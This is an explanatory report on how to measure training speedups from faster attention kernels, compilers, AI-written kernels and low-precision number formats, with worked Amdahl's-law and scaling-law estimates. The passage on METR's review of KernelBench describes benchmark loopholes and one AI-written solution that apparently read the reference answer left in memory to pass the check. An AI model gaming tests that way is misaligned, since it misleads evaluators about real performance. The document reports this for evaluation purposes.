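The softmax makes it hard to process attention scores tile by tile. This step turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1 by replacing each score x with eˣ and dividing by the sum over the whole row, so it seems to need the complete row at once. To prevent overflow, software also subtracts the row's highest score, m, from each score before taking exponentials.

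FlashAttention keeps a running maximum m and a running sum ℓ for each row. When a new tile contains a higher score, the kernel scales the old sum down to the new maximum before adding the tile's exponentials:

**ℓ(new) = e^(m(old) − m(new)) × ℓ(old) + sum of e^(x − m(new)) over the new tile**

It applies the same correction to the partly finished output. After the last tile, the result matches ordinary softmax, apart from rounding.

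Dao and colleagues timed their attention kernel on the forward and backward passes of a medium-sized GPT-2, using an A100. The kernel executed 13% more operations than the standard version but moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from the chip's slow memory instead of 40.3, and the time fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. Moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds at the A100's memory bandwidth, so faster arithmetic alone could not have brought the standard version close to 7.3 milliseconds.

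The measured speedup of a whole run depends on the baseline. GPT-2 medium trained in 21.0 days with Hugging Face's code and 6.9 days with FlashAttention. If a 5.7-fold faster attention kernel were the only difference, attention would have had to take about 81% of the original training time. Training took 11.5 days with Megatron-LM, which did not use FlashAttention, so Hugging Face's code was probably slow in other respects too. The 1.7× speedup over Megatron-LM is therefore the better estimate of what the kernel added.

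Developers can also use the speedup to train a better model. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took with sequences of 1,024 tokens. The longer sequences lowered the perplexity from 18.2 to 17.5. Comparing only the two training times would show a 1.3× speedup but leave out the improvement in the model.

#### Versions 2 to 4

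The first version used only 25–40% of the A100's peak, while well-written matrix multiplications reached 80–90%. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, made three changes:

- The kernel does fewer operations outside matrix multiplication, for example by dividing by the row sum once at the end instead of after every tile. On an A100, each such operation costs as much time as 16 operations inside a matrix multiplication.
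- It splits long sequences across the chip's 108 processors. The first version divided the work only by sequence and by attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer), so a few long sequences left processors idle.
- Within each processor, groups of threads work on different rows of the output and no longer have to exchange and add up partial results.

Together these changes made the kernel about twice as fast. Version 3 adapted it to the H100, which can run matrix multiplications while other units calculate the softmax. Modular, an AI software company, says version 3 is up to twice as fast as version 2.

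Version 4 is for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, where the bottleneck has moved because the units that multiply matrices have sped up much more than those that calculate exponentials. Stashuk and colleagues cite a model of the chip in which one tile of the forward pass takes 2,048 clock cycles for multiplications and the same number for exponentials. Unless the two overlap completely, the exponentials delay the multiplications. Version 4 therefore calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, and it skips the softmax correction when it can. *FlashAttention-4*, the developers' own account, reports that the backward pass is limited by traffic to the small, fast memory inside each processor, and version 4 reduces that traffic too.

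| Version | Chip | Best kernel speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Kernel speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | – | 25–40% | 2–4× over optimized standard attention |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 50–73% | about 2× over version 1 |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | up to 75% | up to 2× over version 2 |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | up to 71% | up to 1.3× over NVIDIA's cuDNN library |

These shares of peak are not comparable with MFU because they include the work of recomputing attention scores. Dao counts the backward pass of attention as 2.5 times the forward pass, whereas MFU uses a factor of 2. Without the repeated operations, the 63% of peak that version 2 reached in its best backward pass would be about 50%.

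#### How sequence length changes the gain

Dao also timed training runs of two language models on eight A100s without FlashAttention, with version 1, and with version 2. The speeds are in trillion FLOP/s per chip.

| Model and sequence length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 over none | Version 2 over version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.38× | 1.04× |
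| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.38× | 1.08× |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 3.06× | 1.29× |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.81× | 1.29× |

A kernel twice as fast as its predecessor made training 4–8% faster on sequences of 2,000 tokens and 29% faster on sequences of 8,000. If the new kernel is twice as fast at both lengths, Amdahl's law implies that attention took roughly 7–16% of the training step under the old kernel at 2,000 tokens and about 45% at 8,000. Attention takes a larger share at longer lengths because its work grows with the square of the sequence length, while the work in the rest of the model grows in proportion to the length.

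The highest of these speeds, 225 trillion FLOP/s, is 72% of the A100's peak. Dao counts attention in full, so the figure would be lower under CWM's convention. The choice of convention doesn't affect the speedups, because each row uses the same count throughout.

The models are small by current standards, and a new attention kernel would probably speed up larger ones less, because attention makes up a smaller share of their arithmetic. The 3× gain for 8,000 tokens is also measured against a baseline that hardly any developer would choose today. For a team that already uses a recent version, the last column is a better guide to how much the next one might help.

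#### How the chip changes the gain

Code that suits one generation of chips can leave much of the next generation's capacity unused. When Dao ran version 2 unchanged on an H100, it reached 335 trillion FLOP/s, up from 230 trillion on the A100. But this was only 34% of the H100's peak, compared with 73% of the A100's. Version 3 reached 740 trillion on the H100, closing most of the gap to its peak. The H100 is about 1.5× as fast as the A100 when both run version 2, and 3.2× as fast when each runs the version written for it, but more than half of the larger gain comes from rewriting the kernel.

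A kernel can also run far below its headline speed on the same chip. Stashuk and colleagues timed version 4 on a B200 at 1,000 watts. It reached 1,582 trillion FLOP/s in the forward pass on sequences of 32,768 tokens, with every token attending to every other one. Language models need causal attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier ones. With causal attention on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same kernel reached 720 trillion FLOP/s in the forward pass and 485 trillion in the backward pass, or about 32% and 22% of peak.

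Their own kernel takes version 4's approach further. A softmax gives the same result if the software subtracts another constant instead of the highest score, so for non-causal attention they fix the constant in advance and need no corrections. Averaged over 24 test cases, their kernel was 7.3% faster than version 4. That average includes, for the forward pass, a 13% gain on non-causal attention and a 1.5% loss on causal attention.

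Estimates for language models should use the causal results and add the forward and backward times together, so that each pass counts in proportion to how long it takes. This gives a gain of about 10% at 1,024 tokens and 6% at 8,192, but a loss of about 2% at 32,768. If attention took 20% of a training step at 8,192 tokens, the new kernel would shorten the step by about 1.2%.

The gain comes with a loss of accuracy. In the worst non-causal case, the relative error in one of the gradients was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for version 4. Stashuk and colleagues tested both kernels on random numbers, and both stayed within the tolerance they had set. They did not train a model, so a developer would still have to check that the loss curves match.

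Further gains on this chip look small. In one profile of the new kernel's non-causal forward pass, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so eliminating all the idle time would speed up the pass by less than 4%. The next chip, the B300, calculates exponentials twice as fast, so tuning the kernel to avoid them will help much less than it did on the B200.

### What a compiler adds

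A compiler applies to the whole model, so its share f can be much larger than any one kernel's. But its typical speedup s is smaller because it works from general rules. The main gain comes from fusion, so it is largest for operations that do little arithmetic per byte.

In *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025) timed a block of three operations from an image-recognition model: a convolution (which slides a small filter over an image), a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and a step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Their kernel ran 2.90 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 1.89 times as fast as PyTorch with its compiler, torch.compile, switched on. The compiler alone therefore made the block about 1.5 times as fast (2.90 ÷ 1.89).

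That is a forward pass on its own, and a compiler has less to gain in training. When only the forward pass runs, a fused kernel can discard every intermediate result. In training, as Dao and colleagues point out, the backward pass needs many of those results, so the kernel still has to write them to slow memory. Large matrix multiplications also gain little from fusion because memory does not limit them. If the operations a compiler can fuse take 30% of a training step and become 1.5 times as fast, the whole step becomes only 1.11 times as fast, though a test of those operations alone would show a 1.5× speedup.

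Hand-written kernels still beat compilers on the most heavily used operations. *FlashAttention-4* reports speeds up to 2.7 times those of a kernel written in Triton, a language whose compiler makes many of the low-level decisions. But the gap seems to depend on how much control the language offers. Stashuk and colleagues wrote a kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton that lets programmers schedule the chip's units and memory themselves. Their kernel was faster than FlashAttention-4 in most cases, but they caution that comparing two particular kernels does not prove either language is better.

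Software work can also speed up chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD, whose users depend on AMD's own kernel library in the same way. *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) describes a collection of kernels that engineers from Meta and AMD wrote for NVIDIA's and AMD's chips. Its matrix-multiplication kernels are up to 1.4 times as fast as those in the vendors' libraries, which are a demanding baseline. The engineers test them on matrix shapes from real workloads and add shapes as those workloads change.

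If matrix multiplication took 60% of a training step and every multiplication gained the full 1.4×, the step would be 1.21 times as fast. The real gain is likely well below this, because 1.4× is the best case among many matrix shapes. Individual improvements are often much smaller. On one matrix size, letting the chip begin a new tile before it had finished writing out the previous one cut the kernel's time by 2.2%.

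A compiler update can change a model's results as well as its speed. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, recounts how OpenAI's engineers removed an automatic optimization from Triton that replaced a multiplication followed by an addition with a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. OpenAI inserted the instruction by hand in its own kernels, but Barber notes that other users' kernels were not changed in the same way. Someone who compared training runs from before and after that update could therefore see a difference in both speed and rounding without having changed the training code.

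### Kernels written by AI

Language models can now write kernels, and some of the reported speedups are far larger than those of FlashAttention's later versions. How much such a speedup matters for training depends on whether the kernel covers the backward pass, how well optimized the code it replaced was, and whether anyone uses it in a real run.

Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose ideas for optimizing a kernel, turn each idea into several versions and continue from the fastest. On an NVIDIA L40S chip, the resulting kernels ran at 101% of the speed of PyTorch's built-in kernels for matrix multiplication, 112% for softmax, 180% for a convolution and 484% for layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a model.

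The PyTorch kernels in this comparison used 32-bit numbers, but the new kernels could use fewer bits as long as their answers were within 0.01 of PyTorch's. The AI's early attempts at a convolution kernel took more than 7 milliseconds, compared with 1.41 for PyTorch. Switching to 16-bit multiplication cut the time to 3.46 milliseconds, and later changes brought it below PyTorch's. Training runs already do most of their multiplications in 16 bits or fewer, so they would not get this part of the gain. Each kernel was also specific to one input size.

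The task came from KernelBench, a set of 270 problems in which a model receives PyTorch code and must write a faster equivalent. In early 2025 the AI evaluator METR reviewed the benchmark and removed 45 of the 250 problems in the first three levels as unsuitable, as described in its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*. In some, every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Since the benchmark tolerated errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. Others had outputs that barely depended on the input, so a kernel could store the answer and return it each time. One problem was to compute the average of a softmax, which is always the same number because the weights add up to 1.

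METR also had to check the solutions. It discarded 17 that ran work in parallel streams, which its timer could not measure properly. Another was implausibly fast, apparently because it had been given the same memory where the reference program had just left the correct answer. An automatic correctness test would have accepted it, and only a person reading the code noticed the problem.

METR's system with OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an average speedup of 1.81× on the remaining problems and 14 new ones from more recent models. Choosing the best solution from any of the models METR tried raised this to 2.01×. The original KernelBench results, scored the same way, came to 1.05×, less than PyTorch's compiler achieved. Most of the improvement came from better prompting and from up to 300 attempts per problem. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect how little effort went into using the AI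 system.

METR's average does not predict the speedup of a training run. METR counted every failure as 1× and kept the fastest attempt, so the score could not fall below 1. It also used the geometric mean, which gives each problem the same weight regardless of how much time its operation takes in practice. If one kernel takes 90% of a model's running time and does not improve, while a second takes the other 10% and becomes four times as fast, the geometric mean of the speedups is 2×, but by Amdahl's law the model runs only 1.08 times as fast.

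METR also notes that the starting code was simple PyTorch, that each problem ran on a single H100, that none included the backward pass, and that its system could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new requirements. METR tested models from early 2025. Later models are much stronger, but the choice of baseline would inflate their measured speedups just as much. More recent systems sometimes use a stronger baseline. *KernelEvolve Scaling Agentic Kernel Coding for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, for example, measures each kernel against compiled PyTorch code.

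| Result | Covers training? | Baseline | Use in a real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Yes | Rules written by Google's specialists | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, FlashAttention | No, inference | Code already optimized by a compiler | None reported |
| AlphaEvolve at Klarna | Yes | Not described | Klarna's own model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | No, forward operations only | PyTorch in 32 bits, and its compiler in one case | None reported |
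| METR | No, inference | Simple PyTorch | None reported |

AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini has the smallest speedup per run and the best evidence behind it. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because specialists have already tuned the code that large developers run and only small gains remain. A claim of 5× or 10× usually means that the new code was compared with code that no large training run would use.

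Work from late 2026 has moved from single operations towards chains of operations and whole models. In *Dream-RSI* (2026), a system running Gemini 3.1 Pro reorganized a convolution and the averaging and scaling steps after it, and postponed some of the arithmetic to a short final stage. *Dream-RSI* compares the system with other AI search methods, which indicates which method searches better but gives little evidence of the gain over a production kernel. Barber, who works on compilers at Meta, describes two commercial efforts. The start-up Flapping Airplanes has demonstrated a framework that combines many operations into very large kernels for the forward and backward passes. Together's compiler uses AI agents to optimize the software that runs finished models.

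Together also tested how much human guidance its agents needed. Giving them a library of expert knowledge lowered their speedup in the same time by 25–31%. Agents that started from strategies written by experts did worse than agents with a one-line instruction to make the forward pass as fast as possible. If that holds for training, developers may soon be able to produce specialized kernels for every new model and chip at little cost. Engineers would then spend most of their time on the tests described above, since a training run can continue for days before a small error in the backward pass shows up in the loss.

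## Measuring what a lower-precision number format adds

A better kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, so engineers can compare tokens per second and then check that the two loss curves coincide. With a narrower number format they usually don't, because of rounding error, and the run needs extra tokens to catch up. A fair test therefore compares the time each run takes to reach the same loss:

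**speedup at equal loss = (tokens per second, new / old) / (tokens needed, new / old)**

If training in a lower-precision format processes tokens 1.5 times as fast but the model needs 20% more tokens to reach the same loss, the speedup is 1.25×. Few developers measure this, because it means training a large model at least twice. Most publish either a throughput ratio or a loss gap at a fixed number of tokens, and the two figures often come from different models.

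### Which operations use fewer bits

Low-precision training is mixed-precision training, with the narrow format used in the linear layers, which multiply each token's vector by a matrix of parameters. In both DeepSeek's 8-bit recipe and NVIDIA's 4-bit one, all three of a layer's matrix multiplications (one in the forward pass, two in the backward pass) take narrow inputs but produce 16- or 32-bit outputs. Embeddings, the output layer, normalization and attention stay in 16 or 32 bits. The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because many updates are too small to change a 4- or 8-bit number.

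Scale factors keep low-precision numbers in range. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.03. FP4 can represent magnitudes up to 6, so the software divides each value in the block by 0.03 / 6 = 0.005 before rounding. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and decodes to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.3, the scale would be ten times as large, and 0.011 would round to zero as well.

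Smaller blocks limit the damage from outliers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats that represent the same magnitudes but scale them differently. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 numbers, and it must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16, stored in FP8, plus a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds four safeguards:

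- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in higher precision.
- A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers in a block by adding and subtracting them, which spreads an outlier over the whole block. The software transforms both inputs of a multiplication, so in exact arithmetic the result is unchanged.
- Gradients round at random. A 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%, so the errors average out.
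- Parameters share scales over squares of 16 × 16 numbers, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.

When NVIDIA removed these safeguards one at a time from a model with 12 billion parameters, each removal made the loss worse.

### Why speed rises less than the peak

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter model on B200 chips. Training was 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4, although peak throughput is two and four times as high in those formats. By Amdahl's law, both results are consistent with the accelerated multiplications taking about half of the BF16 step. If so, making those multiplications even faster could at most double the BF16 training speed.

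The agreement between the two results is partly luck. The NVFP4 run kept its last four layers in BF16, which slowed it down. But 4-bit storage also freed enough memory for the run to process twice as many sequences at a time. Its 1.59× speedup therefore reflects the memory savings as well as faster arithmetic.

Converting numbers to the narrow format takes time too. The software has to find the largest value in each block, scale and round the numbers, and arrange the results in one layout for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. NVFP4's matrix-wide scale normally requires reading the matrix from slow memory twice, once to find its largest value and once to convert it. Better kernels can avoid much of this delay. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports that NVFP4 training on GB200 chips was 1.47 times as fast as BF16 training when it used NVIDIA's library, and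 1.73 times as fast when it used kernels that fused the conversion into neighbouring operations. The fused version also ran larger batches on each chip, so the kernels don't account for the whole difference.

Bigger models gain more because matrix multiplication takes a larger share of their time. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups over BF16 on B200s that rise from 1.48× for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68× for an 11-billion-parameter one. On a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, NVFP4 raised the speed from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens per second, or 1.85×. Operations that the 4-bit recipe does not change took about 60% of the time. This must be 60% of the NVFP4 run, because the speedup could not have exceeded 1.67× if those operations had taken 60% of the BF16 run.

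### DeepSeek-V3 in FP8

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open-source model trained in FP8. NVIDIA's software already supported the format, but DeepSeek wrote its own kernels to control numerical errors.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two main changes. First, DeepSeek's kernels use one scale for every 128 activations (the numbers passed between layers) and one for every 128 × 128 block of parameters, where common FP8 schemes used one for an entire matrix. Second, the kernels move the partial sum to ordinary 32-bit units after every 128 products. This is needed because DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, whose matrix units keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up FP8 products. In a test with sums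 of 4,096 products, this limited precision caused errors of nearly 2%.

DeepSeek tested the recipe against BF16 on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. The final run was about 15 times as long, and DeepSeek did not repeat it in BF16 for comparison. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as evidence that earlier FP8 schemes were not stable enough to save money. It also warns that new schemes may suit only the architectures and settings on which their developers tuned them.

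#### Checking the utilization

The published figures are enough to calculate DeepSeek-V3's utilization:

**6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip delivered 343 trillion useful FLOP/s. That is 35% of the BF16 peak of 989 trillion and 17% of the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion.

The chip-hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other figure of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pretraining, so the chip-hours correctly exclude another 124,000 hours for longer sequences and post-training. NVIDIA made the H800 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The calculation uses the H100's peaks, which assumes that the H800's matrix units are as fast.

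The FLOP count is too low because it leaves out attention. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each and trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Counting half of the attention scores adds about 14% to the FLOP count, which raises utilization to 39% of the BF16 peak. Attention ran in BF16, so the FP8 peak was never available for the whole model. Dividing attention FLOPs by the BF16 peak and all other FLOPs by the FP8 peak gives a utilization of roughly 22%, which better measures how close the run came to the chip's limits.

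Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in BF16, averaged 342 trillion FLOP/s per H100 on the same 6 × N × D count, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate. FP8 may still have sped up DeepSeek-V3's training, because that model has to send tokens to experts on other chips. Without special scheduling, those exchanges would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek overlapped most of them with computation, but this required setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors. DeepSeek describes the doubling of speed from FP8 as theoretical and reports no timing of the same model in BF16, so the real gain is unknown.

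### Training in 4 bits

In a 2025 experiment, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 run. The loss gap stayed below 1% for most of the run and widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) fell towards the end. The two models scored 62.58% and 62.62% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, though the 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding. The experiment could not measure a speedup because, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers to 4-bit values and multiplying them in BF16.

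NVIDIA moved to real 4-bit arithmetic for the Nemotron 3 models. The loss gap to BF16 was under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the largest 4-bit run so far, which trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. To measure the gap without training a second copy in BF16, engineers took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses with those of the 4-bit run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%.

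That is an easier test than a full BF16 run because each branch starts from parameters that 4-bit training produced, so it may not recover everything lost through 4-bit training. In the first two branches, the gap was larger at the end (0.33% and 0.34%) than near the start (0.27% and 0.28%). It shrank to 0.03% in the third, but training became unstable during that stretch. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, which suggests that the 4-bit format was not the cause.

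*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training in NVFP4 was only about 20% faster than in BF16. The model used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens of a 6-trillion-token schedule and BF16 for the rest, so the speedup over the full schedule is about 14%.

| Source | Model | Tokens in 4 bits | Loss gap | Speedup over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5%, to FP8 | none, simulated |
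| NVIDIA | Llama 3 8B | 1 trillion | "slightly higher" loss | 1.59× |
| *Quartet II* | 3.3 to 11 billion | – | – | 1.48–1.68× |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, to BF16 branches | – |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | – |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | – |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% | 1.44× |
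| *Dory1.0-4B* | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | – | about 1.2× |

Only one row has numbers for both the loss gap and the speedup.

Short tests can mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. An 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning its loss rose instead of falling. The runs in the table, at 160 billion tokens, would have ended long before this divergence.

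#### Does a small loss gap matter?

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a switch from NVFP4, a 4-bit format, to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens of training. The switch improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so NVIDIA kept the model that had trained in 4 bits throughout.

Benchmark scores are an imprecise way to measure the effect of a number format, though. Agrusa and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same 4-bit recipe. The final training losses differed by at most 0.027%, while the MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 9.8% in relative terms. A loss gap of 1.2% is more than 40 times the variation in loss between runs, but its effect on a benchmark score could easily be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a format does not make the model worse, and loss is the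 better basis for estimating compute.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits, based on 465 training runs. In their law, low precision acts like a loss of parameters:

**L = A × N(eff)^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E**

**N(eff) = N × (1 − e^(−P(w)/γ(w))) × (1 − e^(−P(a)/γ(a))) × (1 − e^(−P(kv)/γ(kv)))**

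N and D are still the numbers of parameters and tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Each P is a number of bits (not peak throughput here): P(w) for the parameters, P(a) for the activations and P(kv) for stored attention data. The other symbols are constants fitted to the runs. If all three γ were 2, for example, a model would keep 99.9% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 95% at 8 bits and 65% at 4 bits. Making up for a 20% loss of effective parameters takes 1.25 times as many parameters, and so 1.25 times as many FLOP if the number of tokens stays the same.

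Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 or 8 bits give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and that going below 4 bits may be a mistake. However, they assumed that compute falls in proportion to the number of bits. Measured speeds rise much less than that, so narrow formats are less attractive than their scaling law implies. They also used small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. In most experiments they rounded to integers, and only in the forward pass.

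Later work has moved the optimum and questioned the formula:

- *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fits low-bit floating-point formats poorly, and put the best value for money between 4 and 8 bits. It also found that, at low precision, adding data beyond a certain point makes a model worse, so extra tokens may not always close a gap.
- *QuEST* (2025) keeps the idea of effective parameters but fits a separate multiplier for each method and precision. With its training method, about 4 bits was best, which suggests that the optimum depends on the recipe as well as on the format.
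- *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, found that rounding in different parts of the calculation changes the rate at which error falls with compute. If that holds for large language models, the lost compute is not a fixed percentage and could grow with the size of the run.

#### What the measured gaps cost

The law also shows how many more tokens a run needs to close a gap. Let g be the gap as a fraction of the loss, and t the fraction of the loss that comes from the data term, B × D^(−β). To remove the gap, the data term has to shrink by g/t, so the number of tokens must grow by a factor of

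**k = (1 − g/t)^(−1/β)**

In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, 36% more tokens closed a gap of one percentage point. Assuming β is 0.3, t is then about 11% at a trillion tokens. By this formula, closing a gap of 0.25% takes 8% more tokens and a gap of 1.2% takes 45% more.

These penalties reverse the order of the formats when applied to NVIDIA's measured speeds. FP8 ran 1.33 times as fast as BF16, but with DeepSeek's loss gap of 0.25% it would be 1.23 times as fast at equal loss. NVFP4 ran 1.59 times as fast, but with the 1.2% gap that Agrusa and colleagues measured it would be only 1.10 times as fast. The speeds and gaps come from different models, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but they show that a gap of about 1% can cancel most of a 4-bit speedup.

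*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* gives a separate speed and loss gap for each recipe, so estimating their gains takes less guesswork. The training runs used only 160 billion tokens. At that length the data term is larger, about 18% of the loss, and extra tokens lower the loss more.

| Recipe | Speed over BF16 | Loss gap | Tokens needed | Speedup at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
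| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44× | 0.87% | 1.18× | 1.22× |
| NVFP4 in all blocks | 1.47× | 1.34% | 1.29× | 1.14× |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98× | 2.11% | 1.51× | 1.31× |
| MXFP4 without it | 2.01× | 6.53% | 4.4× | 0.46× |

The recipe with the highest throughput would take more than twice as long as BF16 to reach the same loss. Adding the Hadamard transform lowers its throughput by less than 2% and gives the best result in the table. But each recipe was run only once. Also, on a separate set of validation texts, the MXFP4 model with the transform had a 0.3% lower loss than the BF16 model. By that measure, it needed no extra tokens, and its speedup would be the full 1.98×.

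The same trade-off applies to refinements of a recipe. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that extra handling of outliers cut the loss gap of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.94% to 0.59% over 60 billion tokens, while the full recipe made training 8.6% slower than standard NVFP4. By the formula, closing that much of the gap with more data would take only about 5% more tokens in such a short run, so the fix would lose more time than it saved. At a trillion tokens it would save about 11%, which would probably outweigh the slowdown.

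NVIDIA found that developers can also remove much of the gap by switching to BF16, a wider format, while the learning rate falls. If the first 80% of a run went 1.59 times as fast and the final 20% ran in BF16, the whole run would be 1.42 times as fast. If the switch closed nearly all of the gap, the speedup would be well above the 1.10× estimated for NVFP4 alone.

### Hardware or software?

An FP4 speedup needs circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers and software that can train in that format. A chip without the circuits has to convert the numbers to a wider format first and gains no arithmetic speed. A Blackwell chip running BF16 software gains nothing from its FP4 units either. Because the speedup requires both, there is no natural way to divide it between hardware and software.

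Researchers have counted the gain from lower-precision formats as both hardware progress and algorithmic progress. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, treats it as hardware progress, reporting that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year and that number formats and matrix units provided additional improvements. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, lists mixed-precision training among the algorithmic improvements that let DeepSeek train a strong model with few chip-hours. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who multiplies a hardware trend measured in FP8 by a software trend that also includes FP8 counts the gain twice. The simplest way to avoid this is to compare chips in one fixed format and count the gain from changing formats separately.

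Timing is another reason to give number formats a separate line. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* shows a long lag between a format's arrival and its general use. Using a chip's specification counts the whole gain in the chip's launch year, when hardly any training runs benefit from it. Epoch AI's data are incomplete because the developers of many recent high-profile models have not disclosed their formats.

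Epoch AI also estimates that lower precision made training runs 8× more power-efficient over ten years, a gain of about 23% a year. This figure measures arithmetic per unit of energy, not training time, and makes no deduction for extra tokens. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers would give only 4× if efficiency rose in proportion to the reduction in width. The estimate therefore probably includes part of the benefit of matrix units, which NVIDIA introduced together with fast 16-bit arithmetic.

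Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes a broader trend that compounds to about 29× over a decade. Multiplying 29 by 8 would be correct only if the hardware trend used the same number format throughout. If it uses 32-bit speeds for older chips and 16-bit speeds for newer ones, the 29× already includes the gain from changing formats.

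## Separating faster code from fewer operations in repeated GPT-2 training

Most comparisons are between training runs that differ in chips, model, data and code, so it is hard to tell how much the code contributed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, holds most of these fixed. Since May 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model to the same loss in the least time on the same type of machine, and nearly every record comes with its code and logs.

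If two training runs use the same chips and reach the same loss, the second can be faster only because it uses fewer FLOPs, performs more of them per second, or both. Anyone who can count the FLOPs in both runs can calculate the throughput gain by dividing the speedup by the ratio of the first run's FLOPs to the second's.

### How the competition works

The model is about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), which has 124 million parameters. It must reach an average loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The target comes from llm.c, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2024) reported that llm.c trained the model on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes on eight A100s, for about $20. The same run takes 45 minutes on the speedrun's eight H100s, according to a copy of the competition's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source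 software. By March 2026, METR counted 77 records from 36 contributors, who had together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speedup of 31×.

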